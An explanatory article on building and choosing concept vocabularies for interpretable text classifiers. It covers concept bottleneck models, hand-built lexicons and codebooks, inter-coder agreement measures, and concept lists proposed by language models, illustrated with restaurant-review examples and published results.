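# Generating and selecting concept vocabularies for text tasks

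## What a concept vocabulary is and what it is for

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as a star rating to a restaurant review, a topic to a news story, or "spam" to an email. The accurate ones are mostly neural networks, which turn the text into hundreds or thousands of numbers and compute the label from them. Any one of those numbers may not mean anything a person could put into words. A concept vocabulary is a list of named properties, such as "food quality" or "complains about the wait". A designer has the classifier assess the text on these properties and compute the label from the results, so that a person can see what the label is based on.

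A *concept* here is a named property of a text that a person could judge to be present, absent or graded. "Praises the food" is a concept because two people who read the same review will usually agree on whether it does. The 412th number in a network's internal representation is not a concept until somebody works out what it tracks and names it. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and values in between indicate degree. The number for one text is its *concept score*. With a fixed vocabulary, every text becomes a row of scores, one per concept.

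Researchers turned to concepts partly because they found explanations based on raw input unsatisfactory. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite several recent works that criticize such explanations. For text, these explanations usually highlight the words that most influenced a prediction. But a highlighted "cold" in a restaurant review may refer to the soup, the waiter or the weather. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, add that highlights explain only one prediction at a time and don't show what drives the classifier across a whole dataset.

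The list is also useful to people who don't need a classifier. For example, a researcher with ten thousand reviews may want to know which properties of a review go with a low rating. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a procedure by Movva and colleagues that selects the text properties most predictive of an outcome and states each one as a plain-language hypothesis.

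### How a concept bottleneck model works

A *concept bottleneck model* scores an input on each concept in the vocabulary and predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this design its name and present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and they credit the basic idea to earlier models for recognizing faces and animals. Ordinary neural networks had overtaken those earlier models in accuracy.

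The model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input text x and predicts a score for each of k concepts. The second, f, is the *prediction layer*. It predicts the label using only those scores, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Designers usually make f a weighted sum, which a reader can check by hand.

"Bottleneck" refers to the restriction on f, which should keep anything the scores leave out from reaching the label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, states the underlying assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the concept scores are known, the input holds no further information about the label. According to the survey, when this assumption fails, either accuracy drops or the missing information leaks through the scores in ways that compromise the explanation.

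Koh and colleagues worked on two image tasks, grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing color. They trained f and g separately, in sequence (f learns from g's predictions instead of the true concept values), or jointly, with one objective that balances label errors against concept errors. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint versions had slightly lower error than an ordinary network, 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds, the joint version was the best of the three but misidentified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

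The bottleneck reduced accuracy only a little, but the conditions were favorable. Specialists already used those concepts, and people had already annotated the data with them. The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was. This ties the concepts to the species label more closely than annotating each photograph separately would. Few collections of reviews have comparable concepts and annotations.

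### A review worked through

Suppose a review praises the food, complains about the waiter and describes a loud room, and the vocabulary has three concepts. Food and service each score +1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 if the review does not mention them. Noise scores +1 if the review describes a loud room and 0 otherwise. In this example, training on many labeled reviews has produced a weight for each concept, and the weighted sum of the scores omits the constant term it would normally include.

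| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Service | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Noise | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | −0.1 |

The prediction layer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, giving 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. The sum is slightly below zero, so the label is negative. If the layer is a logistic regression, it converts this sum into a probability of about 47.5% that the review is positive.

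The right-hand column is the *local explanation*, which accounts for this one prediction. Good food raised the sum by 1.2, and the waiter and the noise together lowered it by 1.3. The weights are the *global explanation*, which holds for every review the classifier labels. Food counts 1.5 times as much as service, and noise counts against the restaurant. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, also compute contributions as weight times score, and show users the concepts with the largest contributions. However, weights are comparable only if the scores share a scale, and a large weight on a concept that appears in one review out of a thousand changes very few labels.

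Several rules can be used to divide the total among the concepts, and they could give food different contributions. One adds food to an empty review and records the change in the output, another removes food from the full review, and a third multiplies the food score by the slope of the output. In the example, all three give 1.2. Kůr and colleagues prove that the rules always agree when the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, and that the contributions then add up exactly to that output. Neither result is guaranteed for a more complicated layer, such as one in which noise matters only when the food is poor. This is a major reason to keep the prediction layer simple.

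A person can also correct the scores. Suppose the reviewer had called the room "lively" and meant it as praise. A reader who notices can set noise to 0, which raises the sum to +0.4 and makes the label positive without retraining. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. They note that a correction changes only a value inside the model. Setting noise to 0 shows what the classifier would predict, not how the guest would have rated a quieter restaurant. Knab and colleagues add that someone investigating a wrong label can check whether the error came from a score (the review never mentioned noise) or a weight.

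### The forms a concept can take

The simplest kind of concept is a category of words. "Food praise" might be a list containing "delicious", "tasty" and "fresh", and the score is the share of the review's words on the list. An aspect with several values requires more judgment. Ludan and colleagues use "menu variety", which can be high, low, mixed or unmentioned. Other vocabularies consist of short phrases. To illustrate sentiment classification, Knab and colleagues show a restaurant review with the concepts "Overpriced", "Favourite" and "Amazing flavors". A yes/no question, such as "Does the reviewer complain about the wait?", is stricter, since the answer is 1 or 0 and anyone can try to answer it.

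A learned feature with a name attached differs from the other kinds of concept because its scores exist before anyone knows what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features out of many, produces the scores. A language model then reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a feature from earlier work that was described as "mentions issues related to food safety" and was associated with lower restaurant ratings.

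The choice of form determines what a zero means. Ludan and colleagues give 0 both to a review that never mentions the menu and to one that expresses a mixed opinion of it. Sun and colleagues discard negative scores because they found it unclear whether a negative value meant that the concept was absent or that its opposite was present. For "friendly staff", a negative value could mean that the review doesn't mention the staff or that it describes a rude waiter.

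### What to ask of a vocabulary

*Discriminativeness* is how well a concept separates texts with different labels. In an example from Ludan and colleagues, a three-star review and a five-star review both praise the food and the atmosphere. A vocabulary with only those two concepts gives the reviews identical scores and therefore the same prediction, which is wrong for at least one of them. Adding "menu variety" separates them because the three-star review complains of a limited menu.

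*Redundancy* is overlap between concepts that mean the same thing or apply to the same texts, such as "friendly waiters" and "courteous staff". It harms the explanation more than the label. If the two concepts always receive the same score, the weight of 0.8 for service can be split between them as 0.4 and 0.4, or as 1.8 and −1.0, without changing any prediction, but the second split makes courtesy appear to count against a restaurant. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which deals with images, notes that a larger vocabulary adds capacity but may also add redundant concepts.

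*Coverage* is the share of texts, or of the candidate pool (the larger collection the vocabulary was chosen from), that the chosen concepts represent. If the concepts are food, service and noise, a review that discusses only parking scores 0 on all three, and the classifier gives it the same default label as every other review the concepts don't cover.

*Completeness* is whether the chosen concepts are enough to match the accuracy of an unrestricted model. Food, service and noise are incomplete if a network that reads the whole review gets clearly more labels right. Kůr and colleagues use a stricter definition, measuring completeness by how closely the best permitted prediction layer can reproduce the original model's *outputs* from the concepts. A vocabulary can pass the accuracy test and fail this one if predictions based on it contain as many mistakes as the network's, but on different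 reviews. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a rougher check for image models. It erases every concept on the list and counts how many predictions stay the same. If too many do, the list lacks something that the model uses.

The remaining criteria concern names. *Specificity* is whether a concept's name applies only to the texts the concept picks out. "Complains about the food" is a poor name for a feature that is active only on reviews that mention food poisoning, because the name also fits reviews that complain about cold soup. *Validity* is whether a concept's scores measure what its name describes. A "noise" score that rises whenever a review mentions live music is invalid, because it also rises when the music was quiet.

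Koh and colleagues estimated validity by comparing predicted concepts with human annotations on held-out data, and warned that a skewed sample can make a spurious match look good. A year later, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied interpretability tools to models of this type, also on images, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

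### Where the list should come from

There are three views on where concepts should come from. Koh and colleagues take the oldest view, that people should specify the concepts because practitioners such as radiologists already reason with them. Sun and colleagues hold that a language model can replace the domain experts, since one prompt per class yields a full set of concepts at no cost. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnyBottle* that concepts should come from the data, which means finding patterns in a network's representations without supervision, keeping those the task needs, and naming them last.

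Sun and colleagues describe a system called C³M that adds concepts from ChatGPT to human-annotated ones. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) classes both human-written and model-written lists as "top-down", because they exist before training starts, and contrasts them with "bottom-up" sets drawn from the data. It favors top-down lists for their flexibility. For example, a blood specialist could define the cell features that matter for a particular diagnosis.

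I think the order of work matters more here than who does it. If the name comes first, the scores may fail to measure what it describes, whereas if a pattern in the data comes first, the pattern determines the scores and the risk is that the name describes it wrongly.

The camps also disagree about how large a vocabulary should be. Knab and colleagues ask for a set that is sufficient for the task and small enough for a person to inspect, but that standard is hard to turn into a number. For AG News, a standard dataset of news stories in four topics, Ludan and colleagues let a language model propose at most 30 concepts, while Sun and colleagues generated 216. Stammer and colleagues selected about 94 from a learned pool, and their classifier scored 90.36%, compared with 90.42% for one that used 31,477 features from such a pool. They acknowledge that their method cannot find a concept that the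 pool lacks.

Advocates of every approach report that their models are nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones, but accuracy alone doesn't show that a vocabulary is good. A concept like "would recommend this restaurant" predicts the rating very well because it nearly restates the rating.

Finally, the explanation depends on which concepts are on the list, though how much is in dispute. Removing noise from the worked example while keeping the other weights changes the sum to +0.4, so the label flips and the explanation no longer mentions the room. Retraining could correct the label but make the explanation worse. If loud restaurants also tend to have overworked staff, some of the weight that belonged to noise will move to service, and a reader of the new weights will wrongly attribute some of the effect of noise to service.

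## Vocabularies written by people: lexicons, aspect lists and codebooks

The oldest of the three views, that people should write the vocabulary, has decades of practice behind it in the social sciences. The people who write the list can define each concept and check that others understand the definition the same way, and other researchers can apply the list to new texts and compare results. Researchers can also choose the concepts based on theory, which matters most when the theory turns out to be wrong. Suppose a researcher believes that loud rooms lower restaurant ratings. If she puts noise on the list in advance and its weight comes out near zero, she has evidence against her belief. A procedure that picks concepts for their predictive power would have dropped noise, and she would not have seen that result.

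### Lexicons

A lexicon is a collection of word lists like the "food praise" list described earlier, one for each category, and programs usually score them in the same way. The review "The food was delicious but the waiter was rude and the room was loud" has 14 words. If the positive category contains "delicious" and the negative category contains "rude" and "loud", the scores are 7.1% and 14.3%. Readers can check a score by looking up the words that produced it.

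The best-known lexicon is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which psychologists built by hand. Its 2015 edition has 6,548 words in 85 categories (Lin and Morency, 2023, *SENTECON*). Of these categories, 33 are grammatical and the rest cover topics and feelings such as money, religion and sadness. As of December 2024, the newest manual on the LIWC website was the 2022 manual for LIWC-22. The manuals give norms for each category, so a researcher can tell whether a text's percentage for a category is high or ordinary.

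One way to check a lexicon is to compare it with others that people wrote independently. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016), in *Empath*, scored the same documents with LIWC, the General Inquirer and EmoLex, then correlated the scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. The General Inquirer's average correlation with LIWC was 0.876 over five shared categories, and EmoLex's was 0.899 over four. Experts don't always choose the same words for categories with the same name, and the General Inquirer's correlation with LIWC was 0.971 for positive emotion but only 0.745 for work.

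A word-counting program returns the same number every time it runs on the same text. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective*, point out that this kind of reliability can conflict with validity, because critics doubt that automated counts can follow how language functions the way a human analyst can.

Fast and colleagues had a different complaint, which was that hand-built lexicons are small. Many LIWC categories contained fewer than 100 words, and LIWC had no category at all for violence or social media. Their tool, Empath, grows a category from a few seed words. They first trained a small neural network on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction to predict which words occur near each other. The network assigns every word a vector of 150 numbers, and words that writers use in similar contexts get similar vectors. To build "clothing" from the seeds "shirt" and "hat", Empath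 adds three vectors:

query = v(clothing) + v(shirt) + v(hat)

It then collects the words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the sum, such as "blazer", "vest" and "sweater". Three crowdworkers rate each candidate, and the word stays if at least two of them rate it as at least weakly related to the category.

Over twelve categories that the two tools share, Empath correlated with LIWC at 0.900 without the crowdworkers and 0.906 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. The hand-built lexicons matched LIWC about as closely. But Fast and colleagues had picked the seeds and the similarity threshold to match LIWC on a separate set of 900 documents, so the result shows that a few seed words can reproduce a category that experts have already defined. Fast and colleagues did not test categories that LIWC lacks, which have no expert list to match.

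A single seed word can also change what a category covers. Fast and colleagues seeded "death" with "bury", "coffin", "kill" and "corpse". When they removed "kill", the category lost words related to violent death, such as "war" and "murder", and its correlation with LIWC fell to 0.82. Removing any of the other three had much less effect.

### Keeping the categories and replacing the count

Word counts ignore context. "The food was not delicious" scores 20% for positive language because one of its five words is positive, which is nearly three times the score of the review that praised the food. Lin and Morency's SenteCon keeps the LIWC categories but uses a neural language model to score text on them.

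The model turns each word in a category into a vector, and SenteCon averages these vectors to get one point, the *centroid*, that stands for the category. It then turns a new sentence into a vector r and scores category c by similarity:

score(c) = cosine(r, centroid(c))

A variant called SenteCon+ averages all sentences from the domain of interest that contain at least one word from the category. Both versions produce one score per LIWC category, which goes to a linear prediction layer.

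To test whether SenteCon's scores match what readers see in a sentence, Lin and Morency drew 100 sentences of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Six people rated each sentence from 0 to 2 on all 52 non-grammatical categories. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently people rate the same items, was 0.686 (95% confidence interval 0.606 to 0.746). Lin and Morency call this agreement moderate to good, although "good" starts at 0.75 in the thresholds they cite. SenteCon's scores correlated with the human ratings much more strongly than LIWC's word counts did.

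Accuracy also improved. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on three of their tasks. The unrestricted model is a linear layer on the language model's full vector.

| Input to the prediction layer | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | Sentiment of full film reviews | Emotion in *Friends* dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts | 67.8 | 76.7 | 46.5 |
| SenteCon | 86.5 | 84.2 | 47.7 |
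| SenteCon+ | 88.0 | 86.3 | 54.6 |
| Unrestricted | 89.5 | 89.2 | 58.9 |
| SenteCon+, fine-tuned | 93.2 | 95.0 | 59.9 |
| Unrestricted, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 95.1 | 59.8 |

On the emotion task, the word counts and plain SenteCon both did worse than always guessing the most common label, which gives 48.1%. For the last two rows, Lin and Morency first trained the language model further on the task itself. The interpretable version then matched the unrestricted one almost exactly.

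After fine-tuning, SenteCon's scores agreed with human ratings significantly less than plain word counts did. Lin and Morency say the cause isn't obvious. One plausible cause is that fine-tuning moves the vectors of texts with the same label closer together, so similarity to the "religion" centroid partly measures the label. The most accurate version therefore gives the least trustworthy explanations, and Lin and Morency suggest skipping the fine-tuning when agreement with people matters more than accuracy, as in healthcare.

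SenteCon handles words with several meanings better than a lexicon can. Lin and Morency tested five such words, including "bright" and "cool", by comparing each use with synonyms for both of its senses. The scores were closer to the right sense every time, with ratios from 1.14 for "bright" to 1.43 for "cool". Negation remains a weak point. SenteCon+ would put "The food was not delicious" in the positive pool because of its last word, and Lin and Morency assume such sentences are too rare to move the average.

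### Aspect lists

An aspect list names the parts of an experience that people judge separately. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of restaurant reviews labeled for four aspects: food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators mark each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means the review doesn't express a view on it. There is no label for a mixed opinion, so annotators must choose one of the three for food even when a review praises the starters and condemns the main course.

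The dataset began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote each review to change one aspect and nothing else. For example, a worker might turn an excellent lobster into a terrible one and keep the rude waiter. These edits brought the dataset to 15,089 texts. Five workers judged each aspect label, and five workers rated each text overall from one to five stars.

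The two versions of a review differ in little else, so the edits make it possible to measure how much an aspect matters. Changing food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the stars and measured how much the same edits changed its predictions. Food changed them by 1.90 stars and noise by 0.75, close to the true values, but service changed them by 1.42, so the classifier gave service more weight than people did. This comparison requires a fixed definition of "service".

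Abraham and colleagues report that in 99% of the edits, a majority of the five workers chose the label the editor had aimed for. Random picks among the three labels would produce this about 21% of the time. For the star ratings, 88% of texts had a majority, compared with 29% for random picks. Agreement was high, but the editors were trying to make the aspect obvious, and ordinary reviews are often vaguer. When one original review described the food as "average", three workers marked it as negative, one as positive and one as unknown.

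Because the aspects and labels are public, later studies can build on them and compare results in a way that a new list for every study wouldn't allow. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) used all four aspects in experiments on how language models represent concepts. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Bo and colleagues, 2023) trained concept bottleneck models on them.

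### Codebooks and how to measure agreement

Abraham and colleagues started with four obvious aspects. A researcher without such a list works in rounds to write a *codebook*, a set of concepts with a definition and rules for applying each one.

She first reads a few dozen reviews with her question in mind and drafts the entries. An entry for "complains about the wait" might define it as objecting to time spent waiting for a table, the food or the bill. It would include "we waited an hour for our mains" and exclude "a short wait, well worth it". The exclusions matter as much as the definition because most disagreements are about borderline cases.

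Two coders then separately apply the draft codebook to the same sample of perhaps 100 reviews. If they talked while coding, their agreement could come from the discussion rather than from clear definitions. The researcher calculates agreement for each concept, since an average over the whole codebook could hide a concept that the coders interpret differently.

Next, the coders review the cases they disagreed on. For example, one may have counted "service was slow" as a complaint about the wait while the other did not. The researcher adds a rule that settles it, and the coders try the revised codebook on new reviews, since they would remember their answers on the old ones. She repeats this until agreement passes a threshold she set in advance, and only then does anyone code the full collection. If coders never agree on a concept, she can split it, merge it with another or drop it. Dropping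 concepts this way favors those that are easy to spot. Coders will easily agree on "mentions parking", but they may never agree on "felt patronized by the staff", which could then be dropped even if it matters more to the rating.

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that was left to gain:

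κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two coders apply "complains about the wait" to 100 reviews. Both say yes to 40 reviews and no to another 40. On the other 20, each coder says yes to 10 that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 80%. Each coder says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 25% of the reviews and both say no to 25%, for an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. On a widely used scale, 0.6 is the top of the "moderate" range.

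The same 80% can be worth much less when the concept is rare:

| | Complains about the wait | Complains about parking |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only one says yes | 20 | 20 |
| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Each coder marks 85% of the reviews as not complaining about parking, so they would agree on most reviews by chance. The kappa of 0.22 suggests that they rarely mark the same reviews as complaints. Kappa is hard to interpret unless the frequency of the concept is also reported.

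Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders who use a fixed set of labels, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more coders. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For graded ratings like those in Lin and Morency's study, researchers often use the intraclass correlation.

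### Ten labels and one scale

All of these coefficients treat disagreement as error. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, argue that this is wrong for a subject like hate speech, where people bring different experiences to the same comment. In their view, raters don't have to agree with each other, but each must be consistent so that a statistical model can estimate how strict that rater is and adjust for it.

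They first defined a theoretical scale of eight levels, from support for genocide through neutral speech to solidarity with a group, based on academic work, American legal doctrine and the rules of large internet platforms. They divided hate speech into ten components, each with an ordered set of possible answers. In 2019 they had 11,143 crowdworkers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

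A Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, combines the answers. Testers use such models to separate how able a student is from how hard the questions were. Kennedy and colleagues model the odds that a rater picks label k over the label just below it:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high label on this component, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to step up to label k. For a comment with θ = 1, a component with δ = 0.5 and a step with τ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.5 if the rater has α = 0, so the odds of picking the higher label are about 1.65 to 1. If the rater has α = 1, it is −0.5 and the odds are about 0.61 to 1. The model therefore predicts that the two raters will often answer differently. It attributes the difference to their severity and gives the comment a single score.

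The scores had a reliability of 94%. Kennedy and colleagues take this to mean that the data can separate five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in their theory. The reliability was high partly because they deliberately included many comments that looked very hateful or supportive, and texts that differ a lot are easier to rank reliably.

Kennedy and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ten labels from the text and computed the score from those predictions. They describe this as a type of concept bottleneck model. Its scores correlated at 0.843 with the scores from the human labels, against 0.839 for a network that predicted the score directly, so predicting the ten named components first did not reduce accuracy.

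### The price of a fixed list

Kennedy and colleagues paid each worker $7, or roughly $78,000 for the ten components. Each additional concept requires more labeling, and Tan and colleagues note that an annotator may have to read a whole text to label one concept. Cost is less of a problem for lexicons, at least with a tool like Empath. Fast and colleagues checked their 200 categories for $840 and estimate that having crowdworkers sort 5,000 words into the same categories from scratch would have cost $21,000.

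Fixed lists also go out of date. For example, Fast and colleagues note that LIWC's leisure category lacked "selfie" at the time. Testing some theories also requires a category that nobody has written. An earlier study had suggested that people who fake hotel reviews use less spatial language than real guests, but its researchers couldn't test this directly. Fast and colleagues created a spatial category from "big", "small" and "circular" and found that its words were 1.2 times as likely to appear in truthful reviews as in fake ones.

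The most serious weakness of a fixed list is that it can leave out the property that matters. In one review from Abraham and colleagues' data, a guest had hoped for northern Italian dishes and found a menu like any chain's. All five workers marked the food as positive, and most gave the review three stars. The guest was disappointed mainly by the lack of originality, which none of the list's four aspects covers. A classifier restricted to those aspects may attribute the missing stars to the noise, which the guest also mentioned. More careful labeling would not fix this, because the labels are correct.

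Language models can help by suggesting missing concepts and applying them cheaply, but some researchers still keep people in the process. In C³M, Tan and colleagues include the human concepts in the prompt to ChatGPT because, they argue, this helps filter out poor suggestions. Fast and colleagues kept crowdworkers because people remove words that plainly don't belong, even though the crowdworkers barely changed the correlation with LIWC.

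Using a model to check its own codebook is also a problem, because two runs of the same model can misread a definition in the same way and still have a high kappa. People can share a misreading too, and Kennedy and colleagues warn that raters may agree reliably on a biased judgment. But human coders at least come to the definition with different backgrounds, and the researcher can ask them why they disagreed.

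Some disagreements about which words belong in a category have no right answer. LIWC counts "semester" as a work word, but crowdworkers rejected it when they checked Empath's work category. Whether studying is work depends on what the researcher wants to know. Others can see the rule in a written codebook, and a researcher who needs a different one can change it and report the change.

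## Asking a language model for a list of concepts in one pass

A researcher can ask a language model for a vocabulary instead of writing one by hand. Advocates of asking once, before any classifier exists, argue that the model can already describe what distinguishes the classes. Its training data included many reviews and news stories, so it can describe a typical bad review. The researcher can also read the list before training and remove anything the classifier shouldn't use, such as a patient's race.

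Asking also takes little compute. Sun and colleagues needed 14 ChatGPT queries for DBpedia, a standard dataset of short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. Scoring the texts takes much more. They calculate that having a language model judge each of the 560,000 training texts on each of 476 concepts would take 266,560,000 calls. They instead use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector and has to run only once per text and once per concept, or 560,476 times. A concept's score for a text is the dot product of the two vectors, so it measures how similar the text is to the concept's name.

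### One prompt per class

CB-LLM uses one prompt for each class. The prompt for negative film reviews contains four human-written concepts, including "Flat or one-dimensional characters" and "Lack of emotional impact", and an instruction to list 100 others in the same format. The prompt for positive reviews has the same form, with four positive examples. The vocabulary is the union of the class lists.

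| Dataset | Classes | Concepts requested per class | Final list | Examples of generated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 2 | 100 | 208 | "Excessive runtime", "Stunning locations" |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 2 | 100 | 248 | "Excessive fees", "Quick and easy setup" |
| AG News | 4 | 50 | 216 | "fan reactions and opinions", "interest rates and central bank policies" |
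| DBpedia | 14 | 30 | 476 | "The plant's method of reproduction", "The artist's enduring legacy" |

Three of the four sizes equal the number of concepts the prompts requested plus the four human examples per class. For SST2, this sum gives 2 × (100 + 4) = 208. Sun and colleagues seem to have kept everything ChatGPT wrote for those datasets. The Yelp list has 40 more concepts than this sum gives.

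Asking for concepts one class at a time also shows which class each concept came from, and Sun and colleagues use this to correct the concept scores. For each training text, they set a concept's score to 0 if the score is negative or if the concept came from the prompt for a class other than the text's. They then train a network to reproduce the corrected scores.

The correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 94.5% on AG News, compared with 97.8% and 95.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned network. The improvement comes from putting the label into the scores, not from better concepts, since the list did not change. If a positive review includes a complaint about the price, the correction still sets "Overpriced" to 0, while "Engaging podcasts", which is on the positive list, keeps any small positive similarity to the text.

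### Extending a human list

In C³M, Tan and colleagues extended a human list of concepts by asking ChatGPT what other features matter when judging, say, whether a movie is good. For the CEBaB restaurant reviews, ChatGPT suggested nine concepts beyond the original four, then labeled every review as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. Tan and colleagues dropped parking, Wi-Fi and child-friendliness because reviews rarely mention them (98.0%, 99.4% and 93.2% of reviews were labeled unknown). They kept cleanliness, at 91.8% unknown, along with price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area, for a total of ten concepts. For film reviews, they added soundtrack, directing, background setting and editing to the original four concepts, for a total of eight.

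It is hard to tell what the extra concepts contributed, because Tan and colleagues added new training texts at the same time. These are their accuracies for one network, RoBERTa:

| Model | Restaurants, original data | Restaurants, extended data | Films, original data | Films, extended data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 71.4 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 99.1 |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.0 | 69.9 | 82.3 | 98.5 |
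| Concept bottleneck, C³M training | – | 72.9 | – | 99.7 |

C³M training blends examples that have human concept labels with examples that have ChatGPT's, to reduce the harm from errors in ChatGPT's labels. Training on the extended restaurant data made the bottleneck model worse without this blending and 1.9 points better with it, but the network without concepts also improved by 1.8 points just from the added texts. The film data grew from 100 training reviews to 1,100, and both kinds of model improved greatly. Adding the concepts without the texts would have separated their effects.

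The labels also call for caution, because ChatGPT agreed with people on 69.2% to 78.7% of labels for the four restaurant concepts that people had labeled, and on 60.5% to 73.0% for the film concepts. The added concepts have only ChatGPT's labels, so a high score for predicting them shows that the network has learned to imitate ChatGPT.

### Showing the model some text

CB-LLM's prompts describe the classes but include no texts from the dataset, so ChatGPT can only list what such texts usually contain. The alternative is to put samples in the prompt. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of this kind, which takes two sets of texts and searches for a description, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one set than of the other.

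The method has two steps. First, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task reads a few samples from each set and completes a sentence about how the sets differ. Only a few samples fit in a prompt, so a description may fit them by chance. The second step therefore uses another model, the verifier, to check how often each description holds on a larger sample, and ranks the descriptions by the result.

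Suppose the two sets are one-star and five-star restaurant reviews, and the candidates are "mentions the food" and "complains about the wait". If 90% of the one-star reviews and 88% of the five-star reviews mention the food, the difference is only 2 points. If 40% and 5% complain about the wait, the difference is 35 points, so that concept ranks much higher. Tan and colleagues' filter would favor "mentions the food" because it counts only how often reviews mention a concept.

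Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 real classification tasks for which people had written descriptions of the difference. Without fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced a description similar to the human one only 7% of the time. Fine-tuning and verification together raised this to 61%, and the best system, which used the 175-billion-parameter version, reached 76%. These models are old, and a current one would probably need less help to make good proposals.

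The test required only one good description per task, though, while a vocabulary needs many. When the two sets are the classes themselves, ranking by difference also favors descriptions that restate the label, such as "is positive".

### One round of questions for clinical notes

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, also show the model real texts, but ask it for a whole list. Their task is to predict from a hospital admission note whether a patient in intensive care will die. They sampled 1,000 notes, half from patients who died, and had a language model read each one and write 20 questions that would help with the prediction. They told the model to keep the questions general, so "What is the patient's age?" was acceptable but "Is the patient's age 60?" was not. Each question came with a short name and an importance score between 0 and 1.

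The result was 20,000 candidates, many of them rewordings of each other. K and colleagues grouped candidates that had exactly the same question or name, including those connected only through a series of such matches. They added up the importance scores in each group and kept the 50 groups with the highest totals, with one question to represent each. The language model then answered all 50 questions for every patient, writing "N/A" where the note had no answer, and a smaller language model learned to predict death from the answers.

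K and colleagues present this as an alternative to the iterative method of Ludan and colleagues, which in each round trains a classifier and uses its worst errors to ask for new concepts. They argue that repeated training on the full dataset takes a lot of computation, and note that Ludan and colleagues tested on only about 250 examples per dataset. A fixed list also lets the model answer every question in one reading of a note, whereas an iterative method has to return to the texts whenever it adds a concept.

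K and colleagues compared ClinStructor with a model trained directly on the notes, not with an iterative method, so we can't tell from their results whether a second round would have found better questions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Their best models using the 50 answers scored 0.860 and 0.869, depending on which language model had written the questions, against 0.889 and 0.882 for direct training. The top 10 questions gave 0.849 with one language model and 0.741 with the other, which reached 0.849 with 20 questions.

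ClinStructor's final predictor is a neural network that reads the answers as text, so it is harder to interpret than the weighted sum in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. A doctor can see which information went into the prediction but, as K and colleagues acknowledge, not how much each answer counted.

### Adjectives as a uniform format

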